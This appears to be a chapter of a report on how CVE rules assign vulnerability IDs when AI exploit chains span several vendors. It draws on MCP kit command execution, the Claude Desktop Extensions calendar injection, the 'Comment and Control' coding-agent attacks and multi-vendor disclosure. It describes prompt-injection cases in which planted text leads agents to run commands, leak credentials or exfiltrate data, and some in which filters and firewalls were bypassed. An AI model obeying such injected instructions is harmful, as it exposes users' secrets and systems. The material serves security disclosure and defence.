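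### Anthropic's MCP kits

A 2026 dispute shows how the rule applies to a component simpler than a model. A program can start a tool server on the same computer through one of the MCP kits, which runs a command the developer supplies. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the kits run any command they receive. If the command doesn't start a server, the kit returns an error, but only after running it.

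This is harmless when the developer writes the command but dangerous when the program lets somebody else supply it. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, open to the internet with a settings page where anybody could enter a command.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. OX proposed that the kits accept only commands from a declared list, block risky programs by default, or require developers to switch on a clearly named unsafe mode. It also wanted marketplaces to verify the servers they list. Anthropic declined, saying it believed the design "does represent a secure default". It later advised caution with such servers in its security documentation. LangChain, whose library passes the command to Anthropic's kit, said application authors must check input from untrusted sources.

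OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists CVE IDs for twelve products and none for the kits. Some of the outcomes were:

| Software | CVE ID | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's MCP kits | None | Changed the documentation, not the code |
| LangChain's MCP adapters | None | Left checking to application authors |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit | None | Rejected the report |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Restricted the commands and who can enter them |
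| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched its own website |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Added a warning |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Already had a filter, which OX bypassed |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | No fix listed |
| Letta | None | Patched its own website |

NVIDIA's entry is awkward because the company wants CVEs assigned to frameworks. NVIDIA could argue, without contradicting itself, that the flaw is one level higher, in the applications that pass on a stranger's command, but OX doesn't report NVIDIA's reasons.

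OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that one change to the official kits would have protected every project built on them. OX found more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable. The download figure in its title is a poor measure of risk because a program isn't exposed if its developer wrote the command. OX sells software that detects the pattern.

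Under rule 4.2.14, the IDs went to the right products. In OX's own example of intended use, a developer writes a fixed command, which is a secure way to use the kit. Rule 4.2.13 requires products that share vulnerable code to share one ID, but it would apply here only if the kit's code is itself the vulnerability. That is harder to argue, because the kit does what its documentation describes.

flyingpenguin answers with the case of Flowise, whose developers did what Anthropic asks and filtered the input. They allowed only certain programs to run, and OX got round this by having a permitted program run the forbidden command. The writer concludes that an application can't make up for the kit's design, and promotes a tool of their own as the alternative. But Flowise's filter checked the program's name and allowed users to choose what the program then did. A menu of complete commands written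 by the developer would have been safe, and OX suggested that too. The Flowise case shows that developers can easily get this wrong, which is a good reason to add OX's unsafe mode. It doesn't show that secure use is impossible.

LiteLLM, which gives developers one interface to many companies' models, took responsibility for the fix, though Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, describe the flaw as command injection "via Anthropic's MCP SDK". The fix allows only seven programs, checks the command again before it runs, and limits two preview functions to administrators. One of the seven is npx, the program OX used against Flowise, so the limits on who can enter a command probably matter more than the list of allowed programs.

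MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) describes the flaw as LiteLLM's and doesn't mention the kit, though its vendor and product fields contain only "n/a". In the same record, CISA scores the flaw 9.8 on the assumption that the attacker needs no account, but LiteLLM says an attacker needed a valid key, which would lower the score to 8.8. According to Enginsight, LiteLLM received a second ID, CVE-2026-42271, for the preview functions, although LiteLLM's post had treated them as part of the first. LiteLLM's developers traced the problem to the kit, which has no ID.

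Unlike most of these attacks, the one on the programming tool Windsurf requires the model to obey the attacker. Hidden text on a web page made the assistant add a malicious server to Windsurf's settings file, and the server's command ran without approval. OX found the same weakness in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those tools ask the user at least once before the file changes, so their makers don't count it as a vulnerability. OX attributes the difference to the integrator's approval step, not to the models. That step decided which product got the vulnerability ID, even though OX warns that users may click without knowing what will change.

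### Claude Desktop Extensions

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users install in Anthropic's desktop app with one click. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (February 2026) reports that the extensions run without a sandbox and with full access to the computer.

In LayerX's test, a calendar event called "Task Management" contained instructions to download code and run its build file. The user asked Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and then "take care of it". Claude read the event and ran the code through another extension that can execute commands.

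LayerX blames both the model and the app. It calls Claude's assumption about the request "the critical failure", and it says no fixed safeguard prevents calendar text from reaching a tool that runs commands. The model's responsibility is less clear than in Dana's case because the user did ask for something to be done about the events, though a careful assistant would have asked what the user wanted done.

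Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Its spokesperson said the user must have deliberately installed the tools involved and given them permission to run without prompts. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* also quotes Anthropic as saying that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices". LayerX says the attack involves no confirmation prompt, but it doesn't mention that permission. Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, so both accounts probably describe a set-up in which the user had already turned the prompts off.

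LayerX itself assigned the flaw a severity score of 10.0 and did not count the user's request to Claude as user interaction. Counting it would lower the score to 9.6 under CVSS 3.1. The flaw has no known CVE ID.

The CVE rules give Anthropic some support. Under rule 4.1.3.5, CNAs should not treat a change that an authorised user makes to the default settings as a vulnerability if it is well documented or commonly understood. But users probably do not understand the change in this case. Somebody who lets a tool run commands without asking has agreed to commands that serve their own requests, but may not realise that anyone who can put an event in their calendar can now supply the command.

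Rule 4.2.14 doesn't help the user either. Secure use was possible, for example by keeping the prompts on. BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE* reports LayerX's advice to disconnect powerful local extensions and avoid connectors that read public calendars. The ID would therefore go to whatever combined the parts insecurely. Here the user combined them by choosing the extensions and settings, but a CVE Record has to name a product.

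Anthropic's refusal is defensible as a decision about CVE IDs but weaker as a design decision. LayerX thinks the app should get the user's informed consent at least once before calendar data reaches a tool that runs commands. Anthropic could add that check without retraining Claude, and it would still work when Claude misread the request. Users would see one more prompt, only when outside text had entered the conversation.

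### When one company makes both

Anthropic trains Claude, builds the desktop app and runs the extension marketplace, so it couldn't refer LayerX to another company and instead placed responsibility on the user. Customers of a company like this can send a report to one place, and the company can repair whichever part is easier to fix.

The same argument can arise between departments when one company owns both the model and the application. Anthropic first filed Rehberger's report of the file upload attack as a model safety issue, although the rule that allowed the upload was part of the product. So a researcher who finds an injection still has to show which part failed.

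Here too, the records tend to name the application. CVE-2025-55284, the record for the leak through name lookups, names Claude Code, not the Claude model. OX's advisory also mentions CVE-2025-49596, a flaw with the same root cause in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. The flaw got an ID in that finished program but has no ID in the kits.

### A new model in an unchanged product

Integrators often replace the model in a product without changing much else. Suppose the maker of Dana's assistant switches to a cheaper model. The new model follows malicious instructions in a price list that the old model ignored, and it leaks the alarm code, even though the mail search and the chat window haven't changed.

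If the vulnerability is that the chat window loads images from any source, it existed before the model was swapped, and an ID for it would already have covered the leak. If the vulnerability is the model's compliance, it seems to have arrived with the new model. Rule 4.1.11 makes it hard to blame the swap itself, because a CNA must not treat updating a dependency as a vulnerability, even if the new dependency has flaws. A CNA that regarded the model as a dependency would have to assign the record to the model.

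To test whether a problem is specific to one model, as NVIDIA asks, a tester can also run the same attack on the same product with several models. If the attack works on all of them, the product needs the repair. If it works on only one, an ID for that model might help, particularly if it is an open-weight model, because people can check which file they downloaded. Most results will fall between these, since success rates vary by model and attacker.

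Upgrading to a more resistant model reduces the risk immediately and through every channel, but only while that model handles the requests, though an integrator may be tempted to report the upgrade as a fix. In Anthropic's tests, an older model answered many of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Customers of a hosted service may have no version number to identify which model read their mail.

An integrator that blocks external images can change models without reopening that channel. It should still rerun its injection tests after each change, because some harms don't need a channel.

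## Disclosing a chain that spans several vendors

Someone who discovers a theft that passes through several companies' products has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and how much to show each company.

Suppose the theft of Dana's alarm code involved five parties. One company hosts the bakery's email. Another makes the assistant and rents its language model from a model provider. The assistant reads the mailbox through a connector that an independent developer wrote. According to its documentation, the connector fetches only new messages, but it lets the assistant search all of them. The chat window loads images only from approved sites, but one of those is a relay, a service that resizes pictures and fetches any address it receives. A researcher reproduces the theft using test mailboxes.

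### Whom to tell first

The assistant's maker should probably be told first. It chose the components and can stop this theft by itself by removing the relay from its list of approved sites. It also knows which model answered and has the system prompt, which the researcher can't see. The connector's developer should be told the same day, because other assistants may use the connector.

The report to the relay's operator can wait a few days, until the assistant's maker has confirmed the theft, because every extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. The wait should be short, because other chat windows may trust the same relay. Telling the model provider is less urgent, because it can't promise a fix by a particular date. The mail host worked as intended when it delivered the email and may not need a report, though it could search for similar messages if attackers are using the method.

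Reporting to each vendor directly is safer than telling only the assistant's maker and asking it to inform the others. The CVE rules oblige the maker to notify the supplier of a flawed component only if both are CNAs, and an independent developer often isn't one.

| Party | Stage | What the researcher should send | What the party can change | CVE ID? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's maker | Exfiltration channel | The complete theft, with the server log | Its list of approved image sites | Yes |
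| Connector's developer | Tool permission | A log of the connector searching old mail | The messages the connector can search | Yes |
| Relay's operator | Exfiltration channel | A request for an arbitrary address, and an explanation of how addresses carry data | Which addresses the relay fetches | Doubtful |
| Model provider | Compliance | The email's text and the success rate over a stated number of attempts | Later training | Probably not |
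| Mail host | Injected content | A short notice, if anything | Filters for similar messages | No |

The report to the relay's operator is the hardest to write. If it shows only that the relay fetches images, the operator will answer that the relay is meant to do that, but if it describes the whole chain, it reveals unfixed flaws in two other products. The researcher can explain that a chat window trusts the relay and that a model can write private data into an image URL, without naming the assistant unless its maker agrees.

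The connector's developer doesn't need to know about the relay or the injection. The developer can confirm, without using any hostile text, that a search of old mail contradicts the connector's documentation.

### One embargo or several

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret while companies prepare their fixes. The CVE Program doesn't require any particular disclosure policy, so the parties have to agree on the terms themselves.

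The assistant's maker and the relay's operator need a shared disclosure date, because publishing either flaw would point to the other. The connector's flaw can have a separate date, since a fix to its search reveals nothing about images. The model provider should get advance notice of the date but no power to postpone it, because waiting for the model to stop following instructions in such emails would mean never publishing.

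FIRST, which owns the CVSS scoring system, publishes guidelines on multi-party vulnerability coordination and disclosure. It advises companies to build contacts before they need them, keep everyone informed, prepare for details coming out early, and bring in a neutral coordinator when that would help. The guidelines are voluntary, and a small developer may never have heard of them, so the researcher should state the planned disclosure date, and what would bring it forward, in the first message.

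### When one company fixes early

Suppose the assistant's maker removes the relay from its list within a week, but the relay's operator wants two months for its own fix. Every visitor's browser receives the list, which is how Ravia could publish the one for Microsoft's Copilot. Anyone who compares the old and new lists can see that the relay was removed and may work out why. Other assistants that trust the relay would then be at greater risk.

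If the maker waits, its customers stay open to a known attack. It should usually warn the relay's operator, make the change at once, and hold back the explanation until the shared disclosure date. The missing entry is a small clue, and most people who see it won't know what it means.

Fixing an open-source connector reveals much more, because anyone can read the new code and see which searches it now blocks. The developer should publish an advisory with the new version, so that users learn about the flaw as soon as attackers can. The advisory can describe the excessive search without mentioning the relay.

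If someone publishes the whole chain early, the remaining parties have little reason to keep their embargo. CNAs should publish a CVE Record within 72 hours of learning that someone else has disclosed an ID they assigned. This is much easier if they reserved the ID and drafted the description while the flaw was still secret.

### Who assigns the IDs

If the assistant's maker is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it has the right of first refusal, so the researcher has to ask it first for a CVE ID for the flaw in the chat window. The connector's developer could get an ID from GitHub, which assigns them for open-source projects. If no other CNA covers a product, a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, can assign the ID.

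A CNA can lose its right of first refusal if every way of requesting a CVE ID from it comes with terms that restrict assigning the ID or publishing the record. So if the only way to reach the assistant's maker is a bounty platform that forbids publication without permission, the researcher may go to another CNA.

What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public:

- If it is public and the CNA refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, rule 4.2.1 passes the question to a Root. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it has to direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A company that has announced in advance that it won't assign IDs for such flaws counts as having refused already.
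- If it is still secret and the CNA says there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute process, for which the rules set no deadline. If the CNA accepts the flaw but won't assign an ID, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort.

This gives a researcher a reason to publish when a company refuses to recognise a flaw, because a public flaw gets a quick decision. But when a chain spans several vendors, publishing all of it would also expose companies still working on their fixes. The researcher could publish only that one flaw, provided doing so doesn't reveal the rest of the chain.

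Rule 4.2.16 covers cases where more than one CNA could assign the ID. The researcher's employer may be a CNA too, as VulnCheck was for MoviePilot. The CNAs should work together, and if they can't agree, the lowest-level organisation that oversees them both decides. Each should ask the researcher whether they have already requested an ID elsewhere. According to the CVE Board's minutes for 3 September 2025, some CNAs were testing a "claiming dibs" protocol, in which a CNA signals that it intends to assign an ID for a prominent flaw. The Board expected the test to lead to proposed rule changes, but the protocol isn't in the August 2026 rules.

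Once the IDs exist, rule 4.1.14 recommends explaining how the vulnerabilities relate where that would clarify the case. If one of them is still under embargo, citing its ID in a public record would alert readers to another flaw to look for. The connector's record should therefore be published without the reference, which its CNA can add when the embargo ends.

The same minutes describe a pilot that would let suppliers add their own status to the CVE Records of components they use. Makers of other assistants could then state on the connector's record whether their products are affected.

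Under rule 4.6, anyone may dispute a decision that no vulnerability exists, the assignment of an ID, or the wording of a record. The CNA should try to settle the matter directly before the formal process starts. A published record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. A researcher who wins a dispute gets a record, but the rules don't require a company to fix its product.

### The role of CERT/CC

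A researcher who can't manage conversations with five vendors can ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which is based at Carnegie Mellon University and sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CERT/CC contacts the vendors, passes information between them, and publishes a vulnerability note with an ID that starts with VU.

CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes a flaw in MS-Agent, ModelScope's open-source framework for building agents. Its shell tool runs commands on the computer. The software compared each command with patterns for dangerous commands before running it, but an attacker could write a command in a form that the patterns missed. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in a document and have their own commands run when the agent summarised it.

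CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and published its note, with CVE-2026-2256, on 2 March, 46 days later. It received no statement or patch from ModelScope. CERT/CC warned users and gave them advice, including running the agent in a sandbox and replacing the list of banned commands with a list of permitted ones. It described the injected text as the way in and the command check as the flaw, which fits the usual practice of recording the part that a programmer can repair.

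CERT/CC's handling of a recent case that didn't involve AI is a better model for Dana's chain, because the case affected several vendors. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) concerns Apple's file system, which can treat two spellings of a file name, such as one with "ß" and one with "ss", as the same file. Some programs compared the spellings exactly, so an attacker could use the other spelling to get past a rule meant to protect a file.

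CERT/CC notified Apple on 20 May, the Apache Software Foundation on 27 May, the Dart project on 10 June and the company behind Deno on 26 June. It published on 16 November, 180 days after the first notice. At least five programs had their own CVE IDs. Apple appears as "Not Affected", although the attack depends on how its file system matches names. The Apache Commons project rejected the report, saying that any flaw would be in "that downstream code", but offered to help build a feature that does the check correctly.

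A language model's role in an exploit chain is roughly that of Apple's file system. Other programs fail to allow for how it behaves, and those programs get the CVE IDs. CERT/CC also gave the general type of flaw a tracking number, VU#604762.8. A similar number for a model's compliance would let the records for the chat window and the connector cite the same explanation, and nobody would have to decide whether the model should get a CVE ID. But security scanners generally look for CVE IDs, so few would pick it up.

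### "Comment and Control"

Aonan Guan's "Comment and Control" attack on three coding agents is an example of several vendors responding to the same finding. He worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The agents run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a code repository, such as a new comment. Those jobs often hold passwords and access keys.

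SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the three versions. A hostile pull request title made Anthropic's security reviewer run commands and post the credentials it found as a review finding or a log entry. Comments on an issue made Google's agent reveal an API key. Guan put the instructions for GitHub's Copilot Agent in a hidden comment, and they got past the secret filter and the network firewall. A person had to assign the issue to Copilot, but the other two attacks started automatically.

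The attacker's text came in through GitHub and the credentials went out through it, whichever company had made the agent. All three companies confirmed the findings, and Guan published them together in April 2026.

| Company | Answer | Bounty | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical | $100 | Blocked one command, `ps`, which lists running programs |
| Google | Confirmed it | $1,337 | Added warnings to the system prompt |
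| GitHub | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 | None reported |

The company that gave the flaw the highest severity rating paid the least. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, according to The Next Web, but paid in March.

Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording. He hadn't tried a full bypass after Anthropic's change. Blocking `ps` removes only one way of finding the credentials. Guan argued that a security reviewer should have only the tools it needs for reviewing, which is also OWASP's first recommendation.

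None of the three companies had assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory when The Next Web reported on the case. The lack of IDs and advisories matters more here than it did for Copilot's mail assistant, which Microsoft repaired on its own servers. A team can pin its workflow to a specific version of one of these agents, and the workflow will keep running that version until somebody changes the setting. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign an ID if other people have to act on it, as these teams do.

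A joint advisory would have suited the case, because the attacks were so similar that attackers would have learned from one company's early notice how to try the other two. But the three companies are competitors, and there is no mention of coordination between them in published accounts.

Similar reports have followed. In *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill (2026) reports that researchers disclosed critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that August. Possible results included credential theft. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content. A company that owns one stage of a chain may be well placed to notice a flaw in a competitor's stage, but it also has a commercial reason to publicise the flaw.

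### What goes wrong most often

Nobody has counted how often each kind of failure occurs, but three recur in these cases. First, there is often nobody to tell. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, and ModelScope gave CERT/CC no statement. Second, it may be unclear who should assign the ID for a flaw in a dependency or an abandoned project. Daniel Larson of CISA said at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum that AI tools were finding such flaws. If Dana's connector turned out to be abandoned, the assistant's maker would have to replace it. Third, suppliers that do have a contact may be too overloaded to check a report before the planned publication date.

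Vendors also describe their own part as intended behaviour, and each may be right. The relay is supposed to fetch pictures and the mail host to deliver mail. Arguing with each company about its own part will probably achieve little. The researcher can ask the assistant's maker, which combined the parts, whether it intended the result, since its product usually gets the ID under rule 4.2.14. If the maker says it did, the remaining options are the dispute process or publication.

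The third problem is that hosted services change without notice. A researcher's demonstration may stop working because the company fixed the flaw, switched to another model or changed a prompt, and an outsider can't tell which. The flaw can also return, as it did when a new deployment reopened the DNS leak in Claude's sandbox. Researchers should therefore record the date of every attempt and repeat the test before publishing. A CVE Record can identify an affected product by date when it has no version number, so a vendor could give the date it fixed the flaw. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak doesn't include that date.

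### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU is starting to make some of this voluntary practice mandatory. Its Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and its requirements take effect in stages.

Reporting duties under Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to the responsible national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

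A researcher's test with invented data isn't active exploitation, so the theft from Dana's test mailbox wouldn't start the reporting deadline. EchoLeak wouldn't have started it either, since Microsoft listed it as not exploited. If an attacker used the chain for real, the assistant's maker would have to report it even during an embargo. The Act lets the team that receives the report delay passing it to other countries while a coordinated disclosure is under way.

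From 11 December 2027, Article 13 will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source one, to tell whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix the manufacturer has written. The assistant's maker would then have to contact the connector's developer, whether or not either was a CNA. Manufacturers will also have to provide a contact address, have a disclosure policy and publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed.

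The Act may not cover an AI assistant that exists only as a website. It covers a remote service when a product needs that service to perform one of its functions, so a desktop or phone app whose answers come from the maker's servers should qualify. A connector installed with the app is more clearly a "component" than a model rented over the internet.

### AI companies as CNAs

The CVE Program had 502 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) at the end of March 2026. On 14 April, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then led vulnerability coordination at CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Johannes Kaspar Clos of ENISA said he would welcome them as CNAs and mentioned Anthropic as a candidate. According to SecurityWeek, Cerkovnik has since joined Anthropic as its head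 of vulnerability disclosure.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE IDs to flaws that their models find. Participants must have human reviewers check each finding and must notify the supplier before publishing. They can't assign an ID if the supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise, they must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and they may assign the ID themselves after 72 hours if nobody else has.

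This could help with the connector in Dana's case. If an AI company's model found the excessive search, the developer would receive evidence and, where feasible, a proposed fix. The flaw would get an ID even if the developer never replied.

The pilot covers AI companies as finders of flaws, but someone reporting a chain would notice a bigger change if an AI company became a CNA for its own products. The company would have to publish a contact point, a disclosure policy and a place for advisories. It would also be the first to decide whether its model following instructions in a stranger's email is a vulnerability. Anthropic's refusal to fix the Claude Desktop Extensions flaw suggests the answer might be no, and a researcher who disagreed would have to persuade a Root.

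The two roles could also conflict. If the company that provides the model for Dana's assistant used another of its models to find the flaw in the connector, it could write the public record of the theft's cause and would have an interest in describing the connector's fault and leaving out the model's. The pilot tells participants to consult a Root when it is unclear or disputed whose scope a flaw falls in, but it has no specific rule for a finder whose own product is part of the chain.
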